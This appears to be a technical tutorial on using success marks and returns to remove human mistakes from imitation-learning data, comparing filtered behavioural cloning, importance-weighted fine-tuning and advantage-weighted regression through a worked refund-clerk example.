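# Using outcome labels to remove mistakes from recorded human behaviour

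## What an outcome label adds to a record of human behaviour

Imitation learning methods train a machine-learning system to do a task from recordings of people doing it. The recordings might show a driver steering, an operator moving a robot arm by remote control or an office worker clearing cases on a screen. In the simplest version, behavioural cloning (BC), the system learns to predict what the person did in each situation and then does the same. BC is old but still heavily used. *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (Park and Levine, 2026) describes it as a foundation of large-scale robot control.

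People make mistakes while being recorded. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, warns that demonstrations may contain errors and differences in operator style, so wide coverage of a task does not by itself make a dataset good. An outcome label is a score, or a mark of success or failure, that someone adds after the recording to a whole attempt or to one step of it. Developers can use these labels to drop attempts that ended badly, give more weight to actions that helped, or train a model on everything and condition it on a high score at run time. Whether any of these methods removes mistakes depends on what counts as a mistake and what the label measures.

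### What cloning copies

In an invented example used throughout, clerks at a company decide 100 refund claims. For each claim, a clerk either reads the customer's file before deciding or approves the refund without reading it. An auditor later checks every decision, and a claim counts as a success if the auditor upholds the decision.

| What the clerk did | Claims | Survived the audit | Failed the audit |
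|---|---|---|---|
| Read the file first | 60 | 54 | 6 |
| Approved without reading | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| All claims | 100 | 74 | 26 |

Assume for now that the clerks did not pick the easy claims to approve unread, so that the 60 and the 40 are alike. (In a real office this would be a bold assumption.)

One recorded attempt is a trajectory, or episode. It lists the situations a person met and the actions they took:

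$$\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots, s_T, a_T)$$

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that someone following it takes action $a$ in situation $s$. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) sets out cloning as a short recipe: collect demonstrations, for instance from an operator's logs, choose a form for the policy, such as a neural network, choose a loss function, and optimise. No reward appears anywhere in it. The usual loss function picks the policy under which the recorded actions are most probable:

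$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{(s,a) \in \mathcal{D}} \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of recorded situation–action pairs. In the refund office there is one situation, the arrival of a claim, and one unknown, the probability $p$ of reading the file. The sum is $60 \log p + 40 \log (1-p)$. It peaks where $60/p = 40/(1-p)$, which gives $p = 0.6$. The clone reads 60% of the time, and on fresh claims of the same kind it should survive the audit 74% of the time, exactly as the clerks did.

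Nothing here depends on the numbers. When the learner can keep a separate entry for every situation, the best fit is always the recorded frequency, as *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* (2022) sets out:

$$\hat{\pi}(a \mid s) = \frac{N(s,a)}{N(s)}$$

with $N$ counting occurrences in the data. This is why cloning copies mistakes at the rate at which people make them. The loss rewards a match with the record, and a bad action matches as well as a good one. A neural network shares what it learns between similar situations, so it reproduces these frequencies only approximately. And if the actions are continuous (a steering angle, say) and the learner minimises squared error, the best fit is the average of the recorded actions. An occasional swerve then pulls every prediction a little off course instead of reappearing now and then as a swerve.

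The data seldom come from one person. *Behaviour policy* is the name for the whole mixture of habits, good and bad, by which the recorded people chose their actions. If the record omits who acted, the clone learns the weighted blend, which *Preventing Imitation Learning with Adversarial Policy Ensembles* (2020) writes as

$$\pi_\beta(a \mid s) = \sum_i p(i \mid s)\, \pi_i(a \mid s)$$

where $i$ runs over the demonstrators. Six clerks in ten may always read and four never, or every clerk may read on three days out of five. The clone comes out the same.

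An engineer can sometimes do better than the blend simply by lowering the policy's "temperature" at run time, which shifts probability towards whichever action is already most likely. *Transcendence* (2024) gives an example with two experts who each usually choose a bad action, but not the same one, and who both put some probability on the good one. The average of their choices favours the good action, and a low temperature strengthens that preference. A refund clone that always took its most likely action would read every file and survive 90% of audits. But this works like a majority vote, so if the clerks had read 40 files and skipped 60, the same setting would produce a clone that never reads a file, and its success rate would fall to 50%. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore seems right to say only that cloning "cannot easily improve beyond the behavior policy".

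### Rewards, returns and advantages

Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, distinguishes two ways a human expert can teach a machine. The expert can evaluate the machine's behaviour with positive and negative rewards, or demonstrate the task. A record with outcome labels combines the two, because people demonstrate the task and somebody then evaluates the demonstration.

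A reward $r_t = r(s_t, a_t)$ is the number that the evaluation assigns to step $t$. The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards:

$$R(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t$$

The return-to-go counts only from the present step onwards:

$$G_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} r_k$$

Many authors multiply later rewards by a discount factor below one, but plain sums are enough here. In the refund office, the only reward is the audit result, 1 or 0, at the end of the episode, so the return-to-go at every step equals the return.

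Returns describe what happened. To judge an action one needs to know what usually happens, and for that there are two more quantities, for which Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, and *RLinf-VLA* (2025) give the standard definitions. The value function is the return to expect from a situation if the behaviour policy carries on from there:

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}\left[\, G_t \mid s_t = s \,\right]$$

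The advantage of an action is how much better things turn out, on average, when the person takes that action first and the behaviour policy then carries on:

$$A(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}\left[\, G_t \mid s_t = s, a_t = a \,\right] - V(s)$$

The value of a newly arrived refund claim is 0.74. Reading the file leads to success 90% of the time, so its advantage is $0.90 - 0.74 = +0.16$. Approving the claim without reading the file leads to success 50% of the time, so its advantage is $0.50 - 0.74 = -0.24$. These estimates come from a small sample, and the two success rates have standard errors of roughly 0.04 and 0.08, but the gap between the rates is much larger than those errors.

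### Three meanings of "mistake"

When people say that a demonstration contains mistakes, they may mean any of the following:

- the demonstrator did something against their own intention;
- the action lowers the measured return, which in the terms above means that its advantage is negative;
- the action harms the learner that trains on it.

These often coincide. An operator who misses a grasp does so unintentionally, loses the point, and teaches the robot to miss. But they can also occur separately, as an example with three clerks shows.

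Ana opens the wrong customer's file, notices, closes it and opens the right one. Her decision survives the audit. Her slip did no harm, and a learner may even benefit from seeing how to recover from opening a wrong file. Park and Levine deliberately include occasional mistakes and recoveries in the artificial demonstrations they script to resemble human ones. Ben reads a file, sees that a long-standing customer has lost the receipt, and approves the refund because he thinks it fair. The auditor reverses his decision, so his return is 0 even though he did exactly what he meant to do. Carla approves a claim without opening the file because she read it yesterday, when the customer telephoned. Her approval is correct and intentional, but the recording shows only a clerk approving an unread claim, and a clone will learn to do the same without knowing what Carla knew. *What Matters in Learning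 from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes the same difficulty in robot data: people may act on past actions and the history of the episode as well as the current observation.

An audit mark is direct evidence only of the measured return. In the audit marks, Ana's slip doesn't show up, Ben's considered choice counts as a failure, and Carla's approval counts simply as a success. Even estimating the return requires averaging the marks, since 20 of the 40 unread approvals survived.

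Harm to the learner is the hardest of the three to pin down, because it depends on the learner and the task. Mandlekar and colleagues collected demonstrations from six remote operators of robot arms, two experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced, and trained separate policies on the 100 demonstrations from each pair. On a task of moving a drink can into a bin, plain cloning succeeded 83% of the time with the experienced pair's data and 57% with the inexperienced pair's. Cloning with a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier steps, reached 99% and 92% on the same recordings. This cut the gap from 26 percentage points to 7. Memory helped less on the more delicate task of fitting a square nut over a rod, where the recurrent network reached 66% and 39%.

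If a score falls after a batch of data is added, that does not by itself show that the batch was worse than the rest. Islam (2026), in *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, reports that suboptimal demonstrations made a learner worse when it did not account for their quality, and that ranking them by quality made the same kind of data useful. But Park and Levine trained clones on samples of different sizes from one scripted source, and on two simulated tasks the larger sample gave slightly worse results (50,000 episodes against 10,000 in one, 30,000 against 10,000 in the other). The extra episodes came from the same distribution as the rest, so a difference in quality cannot explain the drop, and Park and Levine have no settled explanation for it.

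### Why the record alone cannot separate a mistake from a preference

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that behaviour alone, however much of it one observes, cannot determine what people were trying to achieve. This limits inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour. Mistakes are departures from what people were trying to achieve, so behaviour alone cannot identify them either.

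Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function $R$, which represents what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all the person's skill, bias and clumsiness. Both are hidden, and an observer sees only the resulting policy, $\pi = p(R)$. They assume the observer knows this policy and the environment perfectly, so more data cannot help. Even so, for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, because a planner can output the same policy whatever the reward.

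The refund record therefore fits clerks who want sound decisions but get lazy four times in ten. It also fits clerks who value their own time and strike exactly the balance they want, in which case they make no mistakes, and clerks who want unsound decisions and read files by mistake.

That last story is absurd, and the natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward together, and the absurd explanations turn out to be short. Three of them take hardly more code than the behaviour itself:

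- the person wants nothing and just follows the policy;
- the person wants to do, at each moment, exactly what they do, and picks the best action by that standard;
- the person wants the opposite of that and always picks the worst action.

Worse, any explanation $(p, R)$ that seems right has a counterpart $(-p, -R)$, where the negated planner is defined by $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. Since $(-p)(-R) = p(R)$, the counterpart produces the same behaviour, and its program is only slightly longer. Simplicity therefore gives almost no grounds for choosing between a set of goals and their exact reverse.

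Given a reasonable programming language, the construction guarantees that short absurd explanations exist. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible explanation is longer than these, but they label this a conjecture. Their reasons are that human biases take a great deal of detail to specify, that people disagree about what is rational, and that nobody has yet found a simple recipe. These reasons don't seem decisive. A sensible account of the clerks could be very long and still be the shortest way to generate their behaviour, if the behaviour really arises that way. The minus-sign argument does not depend on the conjecture. Someone could object that the negated version is a few symbols longer and so loses, but a few symbols is a weak basis for choosing between helping people and thwarting them.

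Armstrong and Mindermann also give an example from poker. Alice holds a strong hand, Bob bets with great confidence, and she calls. She may want the money and have worked out that Bob probably holds worse cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have taken his confidence as a sign that he holds better cards. The same call fits both goals, even though they are opposites. We could watch Alice on other evenings and form a view, but we would be relying on assumptions about what people tend to want and how they tend to err. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and argue that observation cannot supply them.

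### What the label supplies

One source of such assumptions is a model of human error. A common one holds that people choose each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value to them. Applied to the refund office, this model implies that reading is worth $\log(60/40) \approx 0.41$ more to the clerks than skipping, in units set by how noisy their choices are. The conclusion that they prefer reading depends on the model, and the sign would flip if we assumed that clerks lean towards what they dislike. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) reviews work that improves such inferences by modelling people's uncertainty or by learning how they fall short. It notes that this work treats a person's policy as fixed over time, which would not suit a clerk in the first month of the job. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) cites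 a theoretical result that an incorrect model of behaviour almost always leads to an incorrect reward function.

Schwarzer and colleagues propose, as a pragmatic solution, collecting behaviour on tasks where the rewards are known or someone can label them. They use such data to learn how behaviour maps onto goals, so that they can later infer the goals of people whose rewards nobody has labelled. The methods in this report use labels more simply, because they stipulate the reward $R$. Once the company has decided that the goal is to survive the audit, nobody needs to know whether the clerks were lazy, thrifty or perverse. Approving unread has an advantage of −0.24, so it is a mistake by the company's standard.

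The label replaces the question of what the clerks wanted with one we can answer from the data. This suits a company that wants good refund decisions, but it works less well for anyone who hoped to learn from Ben's sense of fairness, or from people who act to *show* what they want. Schwarzer and colleagues give gestures as an example. A gesture may earn no reward even when it does what the person intended.

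The answer also inherits every defect of the reward, which is only a proxy for what people want and can differ from it. Suppose the auditor approves all claims under £50. On those claims, a clerk who never opens a file passes the audit as often as one who always does, so the advantage of reading is zero and no method that relies on these labels can correct the failure to read.

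## Filtering out the episodes that ended badly

The simplest way to use outcome labels is to throw away the attempts that ended badly and clone the rest. Filtered behavioural cloning has four steps:

1. Give every recorded episode a score, such as an audit mark or a return.
2. Choose a rule for what to keep. With success marks, the usual rule keeps the successes. With graded returns, it keeps the episodes above a threshold, or the top 10%, say.
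3. Delete the other episodes, including any good steps in them.
4. Train a policy on the remaining episodes by ordinary behavioural cloning.

Filtering is appealing largely because it leaves the training code unchanged and doesn't require estimating a value function. The method goes by many names. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) lists several, including rejection sampling for language models, where developers draw many answers from a model, discard the poor ones and train on the rest. The paper places return-conditioned models such as the Decision Transformer in the same family.

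### How deletion changes the policy

In the refund office, deleting the failures leaves 74 claims. The clerks read the file in 54 of them and approved without reading in 20. A clone trained on these 74 reads the file 73% of the time, up from 60%, and should pass 79% of audits, up from 74%. It still approves 27% of claims without reading, down from 40%, because half the careless approvals happened to pass their audits and stayed in the data.

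The general rule comes from Bayes' theorem. Cloning reproduces the frequency of each action in its training data, and after filtering that is the frequency among the kept episodes:

$$\pi_{+}(a \mid s) = \pi_\beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(\text{kept} \mid s, a)}{P(\text{kept} \mid s)}$$

For reading the file, this gives $0.6 \times 0.90 / 0.74 = 0.73$. An action gains probability if episodes containing it survive the filter more often than average for that situation. An action that nobody took stays at probability zero. Since $P(\text{kept} \mid s, a)$ cannot exceed 1, no action's probability in the refund office can grow by more than a factor of $1/0.74$, or about 1.35. If the clerks used some excellent procedure on one claim in a hundred, the filtered clone would use it on at most 1.4 in a hundred.

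Russo works out how much success improves. Write $Q(s,a) = V(s) + A(s,a)$ for the chance of success after taking action $a$ in situation $s$. If the filter keeps exactly the successes, then

$$\frac{V_{+}(s) - V(s)}{V(s)} \;\ge\; \frac{\operatorname{Var}_{a \sim \pi_\beta}\left[Q(s,a)\right]}{V(s)^2}$$

where $V_{+}$ is the value under the filtered policy. The two sides are equal when the task has a single step. For the refund claims the variance is $0.6 \times 0.16^2 + 0.4 \times 0.24^2 = 0.0384$, and dividing by $0.74^2$ gives 7%, which is the relative rise from 74% to 79%. A variance is never negative, so exact filtering on success marks never makes the policy worse.

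However, filtering may barely improve the policy. In Russo's example, two actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, and the behaviour policy picks each half the time. Filtering raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the available improvement. Developers can detect this failure without running new trials by comparing the filtered clone with a clone of the whole record, because the right-hand side of the inequality also equals a standard measure of the distance between the old and new policies (the $\chi^2$ divergence). If the two clones barely differ, filtering has barely helped.

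The guarantee assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit. Russo also shows how much an imperfect fit can matter in tasks where actions have predictable consequences. If a clone's average loss per episode exceeds the minimum by $\Delta$, its success rate can fall by up to $\sqrt{\Delta/2}$. An excess of 0.02 could therefore lower the success rate by ten percentage points, more than the filter raises it in the refund office. The record must also contain whatever people acted on. Carla's unread approval, which relied on a telephone call, passes the audit, so a filter keeps it.

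### Filtering more than once

Suppose the company runs the filtered clone on new claims, has the auditor check them, deletes the failures and trains a new clone on the rest. Each round multiplies the odds that the clone reads the file by the ratio of the success rates with and without reading, $0.9/0.5 = 1.8$. The share of files read rises from 60% to 73%, then 83%, then 90%. After six rounds the success rate is within one percentage point of the 90% that the clone would achieve by always reading the file.

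*Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (2021) describes the same update under an older name. The update multiplies each action's probability by its expected return and divides by the value of the situation. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (Brun and Sun, 2026) proves that repeated rounds approach the best policy that uses only actions in the data, and it bounds the number of rounds. In one-step problems, the number of rounds needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best success rate grows only with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, but the constant depends on the gap between the best two actions. In Russo's near-tie, going from an even split to choosing the better action 90% of the time takes 110 rounds. For longer tasks with discounted rewards, Brun and Sun's bound is a power of $1/\varepsilon$, with an exponent that depends on the task.

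These proofs assume exact success rates. With real samples, a good but rare action can drop out by chance. An action that the policy takes 1% of the time has a 37% chance of not appearing in a round of 100 claims. A learner that copies frequencies exactly would then give it probability zero, so it could not appear in any later round.

Repeated filtering also needs newly labelled episodes from the new policy. Russo shows that in the limit, where the developer collects new data after every small training step, the procedure becomes REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm. A fixed log of human work allows only the first round, because filtering the 74 successes again returns the same 74.

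### Where to set the threshold

When episodes have graded returns, filtering them requires choosing a minimum return. A high threshold leaves cleaner data but less of it. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, report results from standard simulated robot tasks that show both the benefit and the drawback.

Cloning only the top 10% of episodes, instead of all of them, raised the score from 18.1 to 75.9 on recordings of a one-legged hopping robot, made while a reinforcement-learning agent was still training. The gain was large because most of the recordings came from before the agent had learned to hop. On similar recordings of a running robot, the same rule only raised the score from 36.6 to 40.6. In a simulated kitchen, where an arm handles several objects in order, cloning every episode scored 62.5 and cloning the top 5% scored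 28.9. Every episode was already a success, so the filter removed hardly any mistakes and left too few examples to learn the task from.

Weaker data can help if the policy is trained on it first. Qin and Springenberg trained a policy on a larger kitchen dataset in which only some episodes succeeded, then trained it further on the same top 5%. The score rose from 28.9 to 45.6. When they replaced the single cut-off with several, so that episodes that cleared more of them appeared more often in training, the score reached 58.2. Scores varied by 6 to 8 points between training runs, so the second gain is less certain than the first.

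Even with unlimited data, a threshold can be too high. Russo simulates a choice among 100 actions with returns between 0 and 1. One action averages 0.9, and its returns vary little. The other 99 average 0.5, with returns that cluster near 0 and near 1. Moderately high thresholds single out the good action and beat a milder rule that keeps each episode with probability equal to its return. But a very high threshold, such as 0.99, favours the worse actions, because the good action exceeds it only about 1.5% of the time, while a typical one of the other 99 does so about 6% of the time. Russo's guarantee applies to the average return under the milder rule, because maximising the chance of being kept is then the same as maximising the average return. With a threshold, the guarantee covers only the chance of crossing it.

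### Why one threshold for everything discards the hard cases

A return depends on the type of case as well as how well the clerk handled it. Suppose the auditor starts scoring claims from 0 to 100, and the office also handles disputed claims, where the customer says the parcel never came. On simple claims, careful work scores 95 and careless work scores 80. On disputed claims, careful work scores 70 and careless work scores 40. A rule that keeps everything above 75 keeps the careless work on simple claims and deletes every disputed claim, including the ones the clerks handled well. The clone then has to handle disputed claims on the job without having seen any in training.

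Success marks cause a milder version of the problem. If simple claims pass 90% of the time, disputed ones pass 30%, and the office receives equal numbers of each, then three quarters of the kept episodes are simple claims. This does no harm to a learner with plenty of data and a separate entry for every situation, because the Bayes identity holds within each situation. But a neural network has to divide limited capacity among situations, and its training loss now counts errors on simple claims three times as heavily as errors on disputed ones, where a company may most want help. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* makes the same observation about its own update, where approximation errors count more in situations that are frequent and have high value.

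One answer is to compare each episode with others of its kind, for instance by keeping the best tenth of attempts at each task. When situations never repeat exactly, the learner has to estimate what counts as a good return in each. *BAIL* (2019), short for best-action imitation learning, was an early method that did this. It trains one network to predict an "upper envelope", a curve close to the highest returns recorded from each kind of situation. It then keeps a recorded action only if the return that followed reaches a set fraction of the envelope, and trains a second network to imitate the actions it kept. Suppose the envelope is 95 for simple claims and 70 for disputed ones, and the fraction is 0.9. The thresholds are then 85.5 and 63, so BAIL drops a carelessly handled simple claim that scored 80 and keeps a carefully handled disputed claim that scored 70.

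This depends on grouping cases sensibly. If the envelope fits every case individually, each episode counts as the best of its kind and the filter removes nothing. If the envelope is too smooth, it acts like a global threshold again. It also tracks the best recorded outcomes, even those that were due to luck. When the labels record only success or failure, the envelope adds little, because it is close to 1 wherever anyone has succeeded and the filter simply keeps the successful episodes.

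Another answer is to produce more successes on the hard cases by giving the demonstrator help. Kim and Barke (2026), in *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning*, study this in language models. Developers give a model hints so that it solves more problems, then train it on the results. Kim and Barke show that the hints also change which solutions the model learns. In their example, a model finds one correct answer 1% of the time and another 4% of the time. Hints change these rates to 10% and 2%, so total success rises from 5% to 12%. But training on the hinted answers without correction has the same effect as rewarding the first answer 20 times as much as the second, though both are correct. Kim and Barke don't think this is always bad. In their own training run, hints helped a model whose few successes came from a handful of problems. In the refund office, coaching from a supervisor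 would help clerks succeed on more disputed claims, and the clone would lean towards the supervisor's way of handling them.

### Filtering as a lower bound on reinforcement learning

Filtered cloning improves on the record and then stops short of the best policy. The reason becomes clearer from its relation to the goal of reinforcement learning, which is to maximise the expected return. Let $p_\theta(\tau)$ be the probability that a policy with parameters $\theta$ produces episode $\tau$, and $\pi_\beta(\tau)$ the probability that the recorded people produce it. As long as the policy only does things that appear in the record, its expected return is

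$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\beta}\left[\frac{p_\theta(\tau)}{\pi_\beta(\tau)}\,R(\tau)\right]$$

Any positive number $x$ satisfies $x \ge 1 + \log x$, with equality only at $x = 1$. Putting the probability ratio in place of $x$ gives

$$J(\theta) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\beta}\left[R(\tau)\left(1 + \log \frac{p_\theta(\tau)}{\pi_\beta(\tau)}\right)\right]$$

Only $\log p_\theta(\tau)$ on the right-hand side depends on the policy. If returns are 1 for success and 0 for failure, maximising that side makes the successful episodes as probable as possible, which is filtered cloning. Qin and Springenberg take this bound from earlier work on reward-weighted regression and apply it to supervised fine-tuning, which trains a language model further on example answers.

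The bound is exact when the policy matches the record and falls away as the two diverge. In the refund office the numbers are:

| Share of files the policy reads | True success rate | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (the clerks) | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 73% (the filtered clone) | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| 90% | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| 100% | 0.90 | $-\infty$ |

The true success rate rises all the way down the table, but the bound is highest at 73%, which is where filtered cloning stops. The bound collapses at 100% because 20 of the kept episodes are approvals made without reading, and a policy that never approves without reading gives those episodes probability zero.

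Qin and Springenberg tighten the bound with importance weights. They choose a second distribution $q$, multiply each successful episode's contribution by $q(\tau)/\pi_\beta(\tau)$, and let $q$ follow the policy as it trains. The bound becomes exact as $q$ approaches the policy. If $q$ is the filtered clone in the refund office, episodes with a read file get weight $0.73/0.60 = 1.22$, and unread approvals get $0.27/0.40 = 0.68$. Cloning the 74 successes with these weights gives a policy that reads 83% of files, the same as the second round of filtering. Importance weighting can therefore reproduce the effect of later rounds on a fixed log, without new claims or audits.

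It can do this because the weights restore information that the filter removed. The successes alone show that reading was common among claims that passed, but not whether reading works better or the clerks just did it more often. The denominator $\pi_\beta$ supplies the missing base rate, which must be estimated from the whole record, including the failures.

The weights can also grow too large. An episode's weight is the product of the ratios at every step. A ratio of 1.1 at each of 100 steps gives a weight of nearly 14,000, so a few episodes can outweigh all the others. Qin and Springenberg keep $q$ a little behind the policy and either clip or smooth the weights, which loosens the bound somewhat.

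Training directly against the failures in the obvious way can make the model degenerate. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* that the learner can always improve its score by pushing the probability of some failed episode closer to zero. Deleting the failures avoids this, but it keeps the policy near its data. Their method keeps the failures but gives them a weight that shrinks as the policy stops producing them. Combined with careful selection of the training data, it brought a language model with 8 billion parameters up to the performance of one with 70 billion on school-level and competition mathematics.

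### How much importance weighting has gained

Qin and Springenberg report their largest improvements on language models. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an openly available model, on 1,000 selected reasoning traces. With importance weights, it scored 66.7% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 56.7% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same traces. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, it scored 64.1%, compared with 60.6%. Both tests are small, and the gains amount to three of 30 AIME problems and seven of 198 GPQA questions. On the simulated robots, adding importance weights to the several-threshold rule raised the score by 9.6 points for a two-legged walker and by less than 2 for the hopping and running robots. In the kitchen, the gain was 3.6 points, which is within the variation between runs.

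The link to theory is also weaker in the language experiments than in the refund office. Gemini Flash generated the traces, and Qin and Springenberg had no access to its probabilities, so they used Qwen's starting probabilities in the denominator. The resulting weights measure how much more likely a trace has become during training, so they favour traces the model is already learning well. That may be useful, but it doesn't recover Gemini Flash's base rates.

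Later comparisons are mixed. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests three base models on subjects outside their training. On GPQA, importance weighting scored 6 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning on one model and 0.4 and 3.6 points lower on the others. On TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, it scored 6 points lower on the same model and about 1 point higher on the other two.

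Most of the successors try to keep the policy from moving too far. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) introduced dynamic fine-tuning, which weights examples by the probability the model already gives them. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025) prove in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* that this also tightens the bound, but find that training then concentrates on fewer and fewer examples. With 10,000 training examples, dynamic fine-tuning raised average mathematics scores to 27.8, against 16.7 for ordinary fine-tuning, but scored 29.2 on medical questions, below the untrained base model's 31.4. Adding a penalty for drifting from the base model raised the scores to 28.8 on mathematics and 42.0 on medical questions. In *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) instead stop training on a token once its probability has risen by a set proportion in the current update. On one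 7-billion-parameter model, this lowered mathematics scores by about 1 point and raised scores on other subjects by 3.4.

Most of these gains come from text that models wrote, where the writer's probabilities can be computed, at least in principle. For clerks, a developer has to estimate $\pi_\beta$ by cloning the whole log, and the estimate is worst for the rare actions that affect the weights most. If the clerks take some action 4% of the time and the clone estimates 2%, every successful episode containing that action once gets twice the weight it should.

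## Weighting actions by their advantage

Filtering the refund claims leaves 20 approvals in the data that passed the audit even though nobody had read the file. Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) scores the action instead of the claim. It keeps all 100 claims and gives each recorded action a weight that grows with the action's estimated advantage, so an unread approval gets a low weight whether or not it passed. The version described here comes from *Advantage-Weighted Regression* (Peng, Kumar and colleagues, 2019), but both the name and the idea are older. Neumann and Peters weighted actions by exponentiated advantages in 2009. Grigsby and Qi (2021), in *A Closer Look at Advantage-Filtered Behavioral Cloning in High-Noise Datasets*, draw a family tree of about a dozen methods and find that many overlap.

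### Where the exponential weight comes from

Peng and colleagues start from the improvement that a new policy $\pi$ makes over the behaviour policy $\pi_\beta$. It equals the total advantage of the actions that $\pi$ takes, added up over the situations that $\pi$ reaches. A fixed record doesn't show which situations those would be, so the derivation uses the situations that the recorded people reached. This is accurate only while the two policies behave alike, which is why the problem includes a limit on the distance between them:

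$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{D}}\, \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\left[A(s,a)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\beta)\right] \le \epsilon$$

The distance is the KL divergence, $\sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_\beta(a \mid s)}$. It is zero when the policies agree and infinite if $\pi$ takes an action that nobody in the record took.

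The next step replaces the limit with a price $\lambda$ per unit of distance. In each situation, the policy should then maximise

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, A(s,a) \;-\; \lambda \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_\beta(a \mid s)}$$

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another gains nothing, so $A(s,a) - \lambda \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_\beta(a \mid s)}$ must be the same for every action. Solving for $\pi$ gives

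$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{Z(s)}\, \pi_\beta(a \mid s)\, \exp\left(\frac{A(s,a)}{\lambda}\right)$$

where $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The price $\lambda$ is called the temperature. A very high temperature gives back the plain clone, and a very low one picks the best recorded action every time.

What remains is to train a network $\pi_\theta$ to match $\pi^*$. Minimising $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \| \pi_\theta)$ means maximising the average of $\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ over actions drawn from $\pi^*$. The record holds actions drawn from $\pi_\beta$, and the exponential factor converts one into the other:

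$$\max_\theta \sum_{(s,a) \in \mathcal{D}} \exp\left(\frac{A(s,a)}{\lambda}\right) \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

This is the cloning loss with a weight on each example. Unlike importance weighting, it doesn't need an estimate of $\pi_\beta$, because the recorded actions are already sampled from $\pi_\beta$. Strictly, each weight should also be divided by $Z(s)$, but implementations usually leave this out because $Z(s)$ is hard to compute. Leaving it out changes how much each situation counts in training, but not which actions gain probability in that situation.

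In the refund office, with a temperature of 0.2, reading the file gets a weight of $\exp(0.16/0.2) = 2.23$ and approving unread gets $\exp(-0.24/0.2) = 0.30$. Multiplying these weights by how often the clerks took each action gives $0.6 \times 2.23 = 1.34$ and $0.4 \times 0.30 = 0.12$. The new policy therefore reads $1.34/1.46 = 92\%$ of files and should pass 87% of audits. Filtering the same record gives a policy that reads 73% of files and should pass 79% of audits. Filtering would need more than three rounds, each with freshly audited claims, to read as many files.

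Weighting can also increase the share of rare good habits more than filtering can. Clerks use the excellent procedure on one claim in a hundred, and filtering could raise that share to at most 1.4%. If the procedure always passes the audit, weighting raises it to 2.5% at a temperature of 0.2 and to 11% at 0.05.

### The procedure

On a fixed record, AWR takes four steps:

1. Fit a value function by training a network $\hat{V}(s)$ to predict the return-to-go from each recorded situation.
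2. Estimate the advantage of each recorded action. In the simplest version, this is the return that followed minus the predicted value, $\hat{A}_t = G_t - \hat{V}(s_t)$.
3. Convert the advantages into weights and cap them: $w_t = \min\left(\exp(\hat{A}_t/\lambda),\, w_{\max}\right)$.
4. Train the policy by cloning, with each action's loss multiplied by its weight.

Peng and colleagues designed AWR for agents that keep practising, so it repeats these steps as new data arrive. They use a temperature of 0.05 and a cap of 20 throughout. In step 2, they blend the observed rewards with value estimates for later situations, which makes the result less noisy than the raw return.

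The cap stops a few examples from dominating training, but it also removes differences in weight among the best actions. With Peng and colleagues' settings, every action whose advantage exceeds $0.05 \times \ln 20 = 0.15$ gets the same weight. In the refund office, both ordinary reading and the rare procedure would exceed that threshold, so the rare procedure's share would rise to only 1.7% instead of 11%.

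### Averaging over luck

The 92% above depends on the true average advantages, but the simplest form of step 2 estimates them from the outcome of each claim, which is partly luck. A claim that passes has an estimated advantage of $1 - 0.74 = 0.26$ and a weight of 3.67 at a temperature of 0.2. A claim that fails has an estimated advantage of $-0.74$ and a weight of 0.025. The 60 claims where the file was read have a total weight of $54 \times 3.67 + 6 \times 0.025 = 198$, and the 40 claims approved with the file unread have a total weight of $20 \times 3.67 + 20 \times 0.025 = 74$. The resulting policy reads $198/272 = 73\%$ of files, the same as after filtering.

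Lowering the temperature doesn't help. The failures already have almost no weight, and lowering it can't raise the share of files read above 54 in 74, or 73%. The whole gain from 73% to 92% therefore comes from averaging the outcomes of similar claims before applying the exponential.

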